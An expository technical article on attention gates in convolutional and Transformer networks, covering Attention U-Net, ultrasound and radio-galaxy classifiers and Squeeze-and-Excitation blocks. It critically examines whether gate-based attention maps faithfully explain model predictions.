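# Attention gates in convolutional and Transformer networks, and whether they explain predictions

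## What an attention gate is, and how its explanations are tested

An attention gate is a small learned module inside a neural network. It multiplies parts of the network's internal representation by weights, usually between 0 and 1, which leaves parts with weights near 1 almost unchanged and nearly removes those with weights near 0. Engineers add gates mostly to improve accuracy, in networks that outline organs in medical scans, classify photographs or text, or generate text.

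Because the network already computes the weights for every input, researchers can also display them as a heatmap over a scan or as shading over the words of a review. Such a display is called an attention map, and the weight that a gate gives to one location, word or other part is called a gate value. Papers often present attention maps as showing what the model relied on, which is a causal claim that needs to be tested.

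### The parts that a gate multiplies

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which uses learned parameters to turn one array of numbers into another. In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, a layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, whose values are large wherever the filter's learned pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of fur. The channels together form the layer's feature map. In the last convolutional layers of VGG, a widely used image classifier, each grid is only 14 by 14, so one cell corresponds to a sizeable part of the image. A gate on a feature map can give one weight to each location, one to each channel, or both.

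A Transformer, the design behind current language models, works on tokens, which are word pieces or image patches, each represented by a vector. Its layers mix information between tokens through several attention heads that run in parallel. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a head derives a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The head compares one token's query with every token's key, turns the results into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. A head therefore already weights tokens, and designers can add further gates on the tokens, on single features within a vector or on whole heads.

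### Score, squash, multiply

Nearly all gates follow the same recipe. For a part *i* with features xᵢ:

sᵢ = score(xᵢ, c)

gᵢ = squash(sᵢ)

new xᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

Here c is optional context, such as a summary of the whole image or a query vector. The scoring function is small. One common form is v · tanh(Wc + Uxᵢ), where v, W and U are learned. Another, which takes less computation, is the dot product of c and xᵢ. Many models then add the gated vectors into a summary, Σ gᵢxᵢ, and classify that. Training normally adjusts the gate and the rest of the network to reduce the same prediction error, which doesn't measure whether the gate marks what matters.

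The squashing function turns a score of any size into a weight, and the choice of function affects how one should read the result. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), treats each score on its own. A softmax divides e^(s) for one part by the sum of e^(s) over all parts, so the weights compete and add up to one. Suppose three items, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and then C's score alone rises to 2:

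| Item | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax | New score | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Under the softmax, A loses more than a third of its weight although nothing about A has changed. A softmax gate also cannot give every part a weight near zero. If all three scores were −5, the sigmoid values would all be below 0.01, but each softmax weight would still be a third. A softmax weight is therefore a share of a fixed total, and the average share shrinks as the number of parts grows. Across a hundred words, the average is always 0.01.

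### Gates and post-hoc attribution

A gate is part of the model's computation, so removing it would generally change the output. Post-hoc attribution leaves the model unchanged and computes importance scores for its output afterwards. Many studies on gates use two such methods for comparison.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that makes a heatmap for one chosen class. The method computes how much a small change in each cell of a convolutional layer would change the class score, then averages these gradients over each channel to get that channel's weight. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative cells set to zero.

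*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a signed contribution. This is the change in the model's expected output once that feature's value is known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. The contributions add up to the difference between the output for a given input and the average output. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, and common approximations assume that the features are independent.

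Both methods account for the layers between the features they score and the output, but a gate value does not. Randomizing the weights of every layer after the gate would leave the gate values for a given image unchanged, because they depend only on the gate and the layers before it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a well-known rule that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when the model's weights are randomized. A gate does not fail this test completely, since randomizing its own parameters would change its values. But its values can reflect the later layers only through joint training, which provides a limited guarantee that they do.

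### Why a gate value is not yet an importance score

Take a model whose score for a class is a weighted sum of two gated features. Feature A has the value 4, a gate value of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 in the next layer. Feature B has the value 2, a gate value of 0.5 and a next-layer weight of 1. The score is

4 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6

Now halve A's gate value and double its weight in the next layer:

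4 × 0.4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6

If the gate on A is halved for every input, the two models give the same output on every input, and deleting A makes a difference of 1.6 in both. But A has the higher gate value in one model and B has the higher value in the other. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) give this freedom to rescale as one reason to doubt learned weights. In their experiment, the gate values ran opposite to the measured effect of leaving features out.

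Rescaling can change gate values one part at a time only where the next layer has a separate weight for each part, as it does for channels or named features. A convolution applies the same weights at every location, so when one follows a spatial gate, rescaling can change only the overall level of the gate map, not the order of the locations. Even then, the size of the features matters, since a gate value of 0.9 on a feature near zero passes almost nothing. Deshmukh and colleagues multiply each gate value by the absolute size of its feature before ranking, which fixes this defect but not the rescaling problem.

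Depth is another reason a gate's weights may not explain a prediction. By the time a gate acts, earlier layers have usually mixed information across the input, so the vector at the word "good" may already carry the "not" that came before it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) give this mixing as the likely reason attention weights often fail to explain predictions in terms of the input words. Their paper presents *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people have marked the evidence for each label.

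A gate value also has no sign, so a bright spot on the map may be evidence against the class. If B's next-layer weight changes from 1 to −1, B lowers the score by 1.0, but its gate value is still 0.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, found many such cases in a model that answers questions about images. When they removed the 10% of image regions with the highest attention weights, the model became more confident in its original answer. Their test removes the feature with the largest weight in absolute value and counts a violation if confidence rises when that weight is positive or falls when it is negative. Among nine explanation methods on six kinds of task, raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying the weights by their gradients, which do have a sign, eliminated many of the violations. Grad-CAM avoids the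 confusion by discarding negative evidence, so it never shows evidence against the class, while SHAP keeps the sign.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that much of the earlier literature conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it is worse off than one who sees no account.

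Human approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its predictions.

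For images, the same reasoning rules out checking a map against the object's outline. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes a car by the road. A faithful map would highlight the road, so it would score poorly on overlap with the car.

One explanation method can agree better with human markings than another, yet be worse at finding the words that affect the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to the predictions on altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, but on all seven, removing the words that LIME ranked highest damaged the prediction more than removing those that attention ranked highest.

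A gate needs this check even though it is part of the model, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, who write, "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." They also recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They gave this advice during a dispute over whether attention is explanation, which both sides had mostly treated as a yes-or-no question.

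### Tests that remove parts of the input

Most tests of faithfulness use ablation, which means removing or blanking out a part and measuring the change in the output. Petsiuk and colleagues defined the two standard versions for images. The deletion test blanks out pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. If the map is good, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to a heavily blurred copy of the image, so a good map gives a large area.

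Blanking out part of an image can create evidence as well as destroy it. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a model may classify an oval piece of image on a plain canvas as a balloon, so they insert pieces into a blurred picture instead. Scores also depend on the shape of the map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that the insertion test tends to favour spread-out maps, which add useful secondary detail sooner, while the deletion test tends to favour sharp ones. A method can therefore rank high on one test and low on the other for reasons that have little to do with the model.

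For text, the usual pair of measures asks whether the highlighted words are sufficient for the prediction and whether they are necessary to it. DeYoung and colleagues write p for the probability of the predicted class and call the measure of necessity comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted words alone)

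Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability drops to 0.30 without the highlighted words and is 0.85 with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 (higher is better), and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 (lower is better). Because gate values are continuous, the evaluator has to choose how many of the top words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues make the scores less dependent on this choice by averaging them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

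Redundancy can mislead both measures. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "a waste of two hours", either phrase may be enough to produce the prediction. Removing one then changes little, although the model uses both. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to such tests' shared assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently. Tests can also miss the direction of an effect. Liu and colleagues checked four established measures, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and none detected the sign violations.

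A more general difficulty is that a masked input looks unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs blanked in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the fall happened because the blanked images were unlike the training data, and only a modest part was due to missing information.

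Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection differently. They argue that for a given model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop, but that a model's response to inputs unlike those it trained on depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers its training started from. For example, if a model is trained to rate single words as positive or negative, one can score a word's importance by swapping it for a special mask token and comparing the outputs. But the mask token never appeared in training, so one of the two outputs depends on a value that no data shaped. Their remedy is to add a masked copy of each example during training, with between 5 and 50% of the tokens left in. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Because it must be done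 during training, it doesn't help anyone auditing an existing model.

### Retraining, and data with a known answer

The other way around the problem is to retrain after the removal. With few features, one can retrain the model from scratch without each feature in turn and record the loss of accuracy, as Deshmukh and colleagues do for the seven features in their study. Images have too many pixels for that. In a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), Hooker and colleagues instead blank out the highest-scoring 10%, 30% and so on of the pixels in every image, according to the map under test, and train new networks on the altered images. Several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ordering of pixels.

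Retraining measures how much the removed part contributes to what a model *can* learn, but the retrained model is different from the one that produced the map. If two features carry the same information, the new model will use the one that remains, and accuracy may not drop until both are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue to the answer.

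The shape of the holes matters even more. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blanked out half of each photograph in a bird dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as a single random rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with the scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle, although neither mask used any information about a model. They then smoothed attribution maps with each of two filters. Smoothing cannot add information about the model, yet ROAR scores improved in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with the other. Spatial gates work on coarse grids, so their maps are smooth when enlarged, and a good ROAR score for one is probably partly due to this bias toward smooth maps.

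Synthetic data offers a firmer standard because the experimenter decides which features contain information about the label. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, 4 of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features on top. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, as if the ranking were a good one. When they retrained it, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone. They count the quick drop as a failure of the test without retraining.

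The result can also be read another way, because the original model may well have relied on features that carry no information about the label. The 12 features shared a noise term with the 4 informative ones, and the linear model in the experiment could use them to subtract that noise. In synthetic data we know which features are informative, but a model can reach the right label using others. Findings on simulated data also may not carry over to real recordings, and Deshmukh and colleagues leave open whether theirs does.

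## The spatial attention gate in medical image networks

Spatial gates weight the locations of a feature map. They suit medical scans because the organ or lesion of interest often fills only a small part of the image. If the gate damps the rest, the network should produce fewer false positives. The medical version adapts a gate that researchers first built for classifying ordinary photographs.

### An image summary used as a query

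*Learn to Pay Attention* (Jetley et al., 2018) modifies VGG so that it must classify an image from weighted sums of its local features. An ordinary VGG network condenses the image into a single vector, g, and classifies that. The modified network uses g as a query instead. At each of one to three intermediate layers, it scores the feature vector ℓᵢ at every location against g, converts the scores into weights aᵢ with a softmax, and computes the weighted sum Σ aᵢℓᵢ. These sums replace g as the input to the classifier.

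They tried two scoring functions, where u is a learned vector:

dot product: cᵢ = ℓᵢ · g

additive: cᵢ = u · (ℓᵢ + g)

Additive gates at two layers cut the error rate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, from 30.62% to 23.19%. Some of the improvement may come from other changes to the network, which also had two extra convolutional layers and kept its intermediate grids at a higher resolution. In a ResNet, whose connections carry features past groups of layers, the same gates slightly reduced accuracy. Jetley and colleagues suggest that those connections may already pass selected local features forward.

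They also tested whether the query affects the map by taking g from one picture and the local features from another, more cluttered picture of the same kind of object. With the dot product, the weights rose around the matching object. With the additive score, the map hardly changed, which they attributed to the values in g often being about a hundred times smaller than the local ones. A stronger reason is that the score multiplies out to u · ℓᵢ + u · g, and the second term is the same at every location. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of a softmax, so g cancels out completely. The additive maps still highlighted the objects, so a map can look sensible even when the query meant to guide it has no effect.

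### The additive gate, step by step

*Attention U-Net* (Oktay, Schlemper and colleagues, 2018) introduced a gate in which the context does have an effect. The paper calls it an attention gate, but a later, different module for ResNet and BERT has the same name. The task was segmentation, which means labelling every point of a scan as, for example, pancreas, kidney or background.

The standard network for this is the U-Net. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the scan in steps to coarser grids, and its second half, the decoder, enlarges them again. The coarse grids help locate an organ roughly but lose its exact edges. Skip connections therefore copy the encoder's finer feature maps to the decoder, which joins them to its own. Oktay and colleagues put a gate on these connections, just before the join, and use a coarser feature map as the context, which they call the gating signal.

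For a location *i* with local features xᵢ and gating signal gᵢ, the gate computes

qᵢ = ψ · ReLU(Wₓxᵢ + W_g gᵢ + b) + b_ψ

αᵢ = sigmoid(qᵢ)

new xᵢ = αᵢ · xᵢ

The matrices Wₓ and W_g project the two vectors to the same length so that the gate can add them. ReLU then sets any negative numbers in the sum to zero. The vector ψ reduces the result to one number, and the sigmoid turns that number into the gate value αᵢ. Training sets Wₓ, W_g, ψ and the constants b and b_ψ.

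Take a location with local features x = (2, 1). Let Wₓ have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 0), let W_g have the rows (0.5, −1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and let ψ = (2, 1), b = 0 and b_ψ = −1. Suppose that the gating signal is (1, 0) where the coarse grid suggests an organ and (0, 1) where it suggests background:

| Step | Organ likely, g = (1, 0) | Background likely, g = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Project the local features | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
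| Project the gating signal | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| Add | (1.5, −1.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) |
| Apply ReLU | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Project to one number | 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Apply the sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Multiply the local features | (1.76, 0.88) | (0.54, 0.27) |

The gate leaves the same local features almost unchanged in one context and shrinks them by nearly three quarters in the other. If a patch of grey tissue could belong to either the pancreas or the bowel, the gate can therefore give it a high value only where the pancreas is likely to be.

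The gate does this arithmetic on the coarser of the two grids to save computation. It shrinks the fine feature map to match the gating signal, then enlarges the grid of gate values by interpolation before multiplying the fine feature map by it. An attention map from such a gate therefore cannot show more detail than the coarse grid, even if it looks smooth when laid over the scan.

The gating signal is a grid, with one vector for each coarse cell. A single vector for the whole scan, as in the photograph classifier, could indicate that a pancreas is present but could not give each region its own context. Oktay and colleagues state that grid gating is more accurate than gating with one global vector, although their tables do not include that comparison. For scans with several labelled organs, they put several gates on one connection, each with its own map, and observed that each gate came to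 focus on a particular subset of the organs.

A gate also affects how the earlier layers learn. If Φ stands for the parameters of the layer that produces xᵢ, the product rule gives

∂(αᵢxᵢ)/∂Φ = αᵢ · ∂xᵢ/∂Φ + xᵢ · ∂αᵢ/∂Φ

In the first term, a location with a gate value of 0.1 sends back a tenth of the learning signal it would send if the gate were fully open. The layers before the gate therefore adjust mostly to the locations that the gate lets through. The second term covers changes to the gate value itself and contains the slope of the sigmoid, α(1 − α), which is 0.25 for a half-open gate but only about 0.01 at a gate value of 0.99. A gate that is almost fully open or shut therefore changes slowly. Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues (2019) report in *Attention Gated Networks*, the longer follow-up paper, that this made training harder.

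In both papers, training starts with the gates open everywhere, and the loss includes a prediction error at each scale of the decoder as well as the error of the final output. Without the errors at each scale, the network might build its output from only a few skip connections, and the gates on the others would have little influence on it.

### Gates in an ultrasound classifier

Schlemper and colleagues also used the gate in a classifier. During a screening scan in mid-pregnancy, the operator looks for standard views of the fetus, such as the profile, the femur or the four chambers of the heart. The network labels each video frame as one of 13 such views or as background. The base network, Sononet, is a variant of VGG, and the version with gates is AG-Sononet.

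The network's gates act on layers 11 and 14, and both use the final feature map as their gating signal. The network sums the gated features over all locations to get one vector per gated layer. It joins these to a third vector, the plain average of the final feature map, and classifies the image from all three. Gates on the earliest layers worked less well, and Schlemper and colleagues suspect this is because features such as simple edges are not yet distinctive enough to select from.

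A softmax made the maps too sparse here, with nearly all the weight on a few locations. They replaced it with a simpler rule that subtracts the lowest score in the image and divides by the total:

αᵢ = (qᵢ − q_min) / Σ(qⱼ − q_min)

For three locations with scores of 8, 4 and 0, a softmax gives weights of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, while the new rule gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The weights still add up to one, but the second location's weight is no longer negligible. The new rule also gives the lowest-scoring location in every image a weight of exactly zero, even if its score is only slightly below the rest, so a black spot on the map can mean different things in different images.

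### Whether the accuracy gains held up

The usual measure of a segmentation is the Dice score, twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect outline scores 1. For the classifier, Schlemper and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found).

| Test | Without gates | With gates |
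|---|---|---|
| Pancreas, 120 training scans (Dice) | 0.814 | 0.840 |
| Pancreas, 30 training scans (Dice) | 0.741 | 0.767 |
| Kidney, 120 training scans (Dice) | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| Pancreas, second dataset (Dice) | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| Ultrasound views, smallest network (F1) | 0.899 | 0.922 |
| Ultrasound views, largest network (F1) | 0.931 | 0.933 |

The first three rows come from CT-150, a set of 150 abdominal scans of patients with stomach cancer. The gates raised the number of parameters from 5.88 to 6.40 million, so Oktay and colleagues tested whether a larger network without gates would do as well. A plain U-Net with 10.4 million parameters reached only 0.825 on the pancreas. Nearly all of the gated network's improvement came from finding more of the organ, with recall rising from 0.806 to 0.841 while precision stayed at about 0.85.

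The gates barely improved results for the kidney, which stands out clearly in a CT scan. This fits the view in *From Convolution to Transformer* (2026), a comparison of U-Net variants, that attention gates help most with targets that are small or have weak boundaries. In ultrasound, the benefit shrank as the network grew. The smallest network with gates roughly matched a plain network with more than three times as many parameters, but at the largest size, networks with and without gates performed almost equally well.

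Later comparisons give less reason to expect a gain. Futrega, Milesi and colleagues (2021), in *Optimized U-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, considered five designs, including Attention U-Net, for a competition with 1,251 annotated brain scans. They chose the basic U-Net because it gave the best results. They also warn that comparisons between designs are often unreliable because medical datasets usually contain around 100 examples. Both original pancreas datasets are about that size, and the main result comes from 30 test scans.

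*U-Bench* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison so far, had similar results. It tested 100 U-Net variants on 28 datasets, and over 80% of them did not significantly improve on the original U-Net when the test data came from the same source as the training data. Improvements were more common on data from new sources. There is some evidence that Attention U-Net also helps on new data, since it scored 0.712 on the second pancreas dataset before any training on it, compared with 0.690 for the plain U-Net. Results for the variants as a group don't establish whether any one design helps, but an engineer with a well-tuned U-Net and plenty of data should not count on the early gains.

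### What the maps establish

Schlemper and colleagues also claim that the gates provide "better insights into how model predictions are made". Their main evidence is a series of attention maps from different stages of training. The maps are uniform early in training and gradually concentrate on the boundaries of the pancreas, kidney and spleen, with rough outlines at the coarser scales and sharper ones at the finer scales.

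The series shows that high gate values shift toward the organs during training. But a bright patch over the pancreas does little to explain the segmentation to a doctor, because the network already outputs an outline of the pancreas. A more useful explanation would show what else the outline depended on, such as the position of the stomach or the spine.

The ultrasound classifier is a better test because its output is only a label. Schlemper and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with a box that experts had drawn around the relevant anatomy. They divided the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. The average score was 0.73 for kidney views, with 92% of the boxes above 0.5. For femur and profile views the average was 0.31, with 2% and 0% above 0.5, respectively.

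They explain the low scores by noting that the map outlines the region that distinguishes one view from another, which need not be the whole object. Much of a fetal head, for instance, is also visible in the background frames just before the probe reaches the right angle, so only part of it separates the two. This is a reasonable account of how a faithful map could miss the expert's box. But if a close match supports the maps and a poor match is also to be expected, the comparison can't count against them. The paper then introduces a more lenient measure, under which a box passes if its overlap is at least half the highest overlap for that class. By this measure, 80% of the profile boxes and 58% of the femur boxes pass.

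An intervention would settle whether the maps explain the predictions, but neither Oktay and colleagues nor Schlemper and colleagues report one. They do not blank out the bright regions to see whether the prediction fails, or blank out dark regions of the same size for comparison. They also do not replace a trained network's gate values with uniform ones, or with those from another patient's scan, to see how much the prediction depends on the map. Their accuracy comparisons show that a network trained with gates can do better than one trained without them, but this could be true even if the map for a given scan were a poor guide to that scan's prediction.

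Later papers relied on the same kind of evidence. *SAUNet* (Sun, Darbehani and colleagues, 2020) describes its network for outlining the chambers of the heart as "inherently interpretable". In support, it inspects the maps and reports that the network produces them for 384 images in 20 seconds, against 24 minutes for a post-hoc method that averages many gradients. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) describes another U-Net with spatial gates, whose designers took maps that highlighted the target as a sign that attention had helped the network focus on it. Neither speed nor a good match with the target shows that a map is faithful.

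### Why a dark region may still have been used

In a U-Net, the gate controls only one of the routes from a region to the output, so a low gate value does not prove that the network did not use the region.

The encoder sends each feature map through a skip connection and also down to the coarser grids. Gates act only on the skip connections, so the second copy passes through the bottom of the network and back up through the decoder ungated. Oktay and colleagues also leave the first skip connection, which carries the finest detail, without a gate. Information from a region that is dark in the attention map can therefore reach the output in both coarse and fine form.

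Suppose that the score for "pancreas" at some point is the gated fine feature plus half of the coarse feature. The fine feature is 3 with a gate value of 0.05, and the coarse feature is 4:

0.05 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 0.15 + 2.00 = 2.15

If blanking out that part of the scan reduces both features to zero, the score falls by 2.15. Closing the gate completely would lower it by only 0.15. The small gate value correctly shows that little passes through the skip connection, but it does not measure the other 2.00 of the drop.

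The gate value also depends on the region that it scales down. To give a patch of liver a low value, the network has to compute features from that patch, and detecting the liver may help it locate the adjacent pancreas. The same ungated route weakens the claim about learning signals, since the encoder also receives them from background regions through the coarser layers.

AG-Sononet has a similar bypass, because the average of its final feature map goes to the classifier without a gate. In principle, the network could label every frame from that average alone, without using the gated layers. In SAUNet, the problem is the spatial gate itself. Sun and colleagues add 1 to each gate value before multiplying, so the gate can strengthen features but never remove them. (A separate channel gate, which weights whole channels, can still weaken them.) Features in the darkest area of a SAUNet map therefore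 pass through the spatial gate at full strength, and those in the brightest area are at most doubled.

### The same task with different maps

Giving the classifier only the gates' outputs removes the bypass, as in the photograph classifier of Jetley and colleagues. Bowles, Scaife and colleagues (2020) did this with the AG-Sononet gate in *Attention-gating for improved radio galaxy classification*, then varied the function that turns scores into gate values. Their network classifies radio galaxies as FRI, which are brightest near the centre, or FRII, which are brightest toward the outer edges.

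They compared four functions. Softmax and sigmoid work as before. Range normalisation stretches the scores so that the lowest in each image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Standardisation subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25, so its results can be negative or far above 1. The table applies each function to three example scores and adds the accuracy of a network trained with it:

| Function | Score 4 | Score 2 | Score 0 | Accuracy |
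|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 87% |
| Sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 87% |
| Range | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 84% |
| Standardisation | 14 | 6 | −2 | 66% |

Standardisation did badly. The other three scored within three points of each other on a test set of only 153 galaxies, but their maps looked very different. The softmax maps were too sparse to be useful. The sigmoid maps marked areas that an observer could not connect with anything in the image, and on average they highlighted the empty sky around the galaxies. The range maps formed a clear patch around the galaxy, although in the two examples that Bowles and colleagues examine most closely, the galaxy appears as a darker shape within the patch.

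Bowles and colleagues recommend range normalisation because its maps agree best with how astronomers classify galaxies by eye and the loss of accuracy is small. This selects the most plausible map, which may not be the most faithful one. The experiment cannot show which map is most faithful, because each belongs to a separately trained network. The sigmoid network may really use the extent of the empty sky, which does indicate the galaxy's size, or its high gate values there may fall on features close to zero. Removing parts of the images could have distinguished these possibilities, but Bowles and colleagues did not try this.

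It does contain some evidence that the range maps are related to the predictions. Averaged over many images, the maps for FRI galaxies have a bright centre and those for FRII galaxies form a ring, which matches the definitions of the two classes. For misclassified galaxies, the maps were less distinct, and the position of the bright spot fitted the predicted class better than the true one. However, a map that only traced the visible galaxy could show the same pattern, because an FRI galaxy that looks like an FRII would produce both an FRII-like map and a wrong prediction.

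Like the choice among the three better functions, the number of gates made little difference to accuracy. Networks with one, two and three gates reached 85%, 87% and 85%, and a network without gates reached 86%. Bowles and colleagues still favour three, because the maps from one or two gates are more spread out and harder to interpret.

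## Channel gates in image classifiers: Squeeze-and-Excitation and CBAM

A channel gate weights the channels of a feature map instead of its locations, so it can strengthen some patterns and weaken others depending on the image. Engineers add channel gates to image classifiers because they improve accuracy with little extra computation. A channel gate produces a list of numbers rather than a heatmap, so it is harder to tell which patterns it has strengthened.

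### The Squeeze-and-Excitation block

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known channel gate in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*. A convolutional filter covers only a small patch at a time, and the Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE) block supplements it with a summary of the whole image. For a feature map with channels u₁, u₂ and so on, the block computes

squeeze: z_c = average of u_c over all locations

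excite: s = sigmoid(W₂ · ReLU(W₁z))

rescale: new u_c = s_c · u_c

The matrix W₁ shrinks the list of averages, usually by a factor of 16, and W₂ expands it back to its original length. With 256 channels, the list passes through a bottleneck of 16 numbers, which keeps the block small. Hu and colleagues chose a sigmoid so that the block could emphasise several channels at once.

Take four channels with averages of 3, 1, 0 and 2, and a bottleneck of two numbers. Let W₁ have the rows (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The bottleneck then holds 3 − 0 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. If W₂ has the rows (1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 2) and (0.5, −1), the results are:

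| Channel | Average | Score | Gate value | Average after gating | Gate value if channel 3 averages 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.6 | 0.62 |

In the last column, only channel 3 has become more active, yet only its gate value stays the same. A gate value therefore depends on the other channels too and doesn't measure how active its own channel is. *UCP* (2020), a paper on shrinking networks, points out that positive and negative values in a channel cancel when averaged, so a channel with strong responses of both signs can have the same average as an inactive one.

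Engineers still use the SE block and its lighter variants. One variant, ECA, replaces the block's two matrices with a short filter that slides along the list of channel averages. According to the formulas in *Lightweight Channel Attention for Efficient CNNs* (2026), an SE block for 256 channels has 8,192 parameters, while ECA needs only a few.

### Position in a residual network

A ResNet consists of residual blocks, each of which adds something to its input. If x is the input and F(x) is the output of the block's convolutions, an ordinary block passes on ReLU(x + F(x)). The SE version puts the gate on F(x), before the addition:

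output = ReLU(x + s · F(x))

The gate scales only what the block adds to its input x. If a channel has the value 5 in x and the convolutions add 2, a gate value of 0.1 lowers the total from 7 to 5.2. A channel with a gate value near zero may therefore still carry plenty of information from earlier blocks, as with the ungated route in a U-Net.

SE networks won the 2017 ImageNet competition. Adding the gates to ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, cut the error rate from 24.8% to 23.3% for about 0.3% more computation. Hu and colleagues also tried gating x instead of F(x), and gating the block's input before the convolutions. Each alternative changed the error by less than 0.1 points. These gates weight different things but give similar accuracy, so accuracy is no basis for preferring one set of gate values as an account of what matters.

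*Gather-Excite* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by much the same team, tested a gate with no learned parameters, whose value is the sigmoid of the channel's average. In ResNet-50, this gate had an error of 22.14%, compared with 22.12% for SE and 23.30% without gates. In ResNet-101, SE had a clearer lead, with an error of 20.94% compared with 21.47%. Much of the benefit therefore does not require a separately learned estimate of each channel's importance, although the rest of the network may learn to give useful channels high averages.

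### Gate values by class and depth

To find out what the gates do, Hu and colleagues ran a trained SE-ResNet-50 on 50 photographs each of goldfish, pugs, planes and cliffs. They averaged the gate values within each class and plotted the averages for 50 channels at several depths.

In the early layers, all four classes had almost the same average gate values. In deeper layers, different channels received high values for different classes. This trend ended in the network's last stage, which has three blocks. In the second block, most gate values were close to 1. In the third, the classes again shared a similar pattern, with a modest difference in scale.

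Hu and colleagues took this to mean that the classes share their important channels in early layers but depend on different ones in later layers. They also concluded that the last gates contribute little. As separate evidence, they found that leaving out the SE blocks of the whole last stage raised the top-five error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's top five guesses, by less than 0.1 percentage points.

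Reading gate values as importance scores can be misleading. A gate that multiplies every channel by 1 has no effect, so values near 1 do not mean that every channel is vital. A value of 0.95 may also be ordinary in one block and exceptional in another. Even so, *Achieving 3D Attention via Triplet Squeeze and Excitation Block* (2025) describes an SE gate value as a channel's "importance relative to other channels".

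If a channel had the same gate value for every image, an engineer could multiply that value into the preceding convolution and delete the gate without changing any prediction. In early layers, a channel's average gate value is nearly the same for every class, though the value can still differ between images of the same class.

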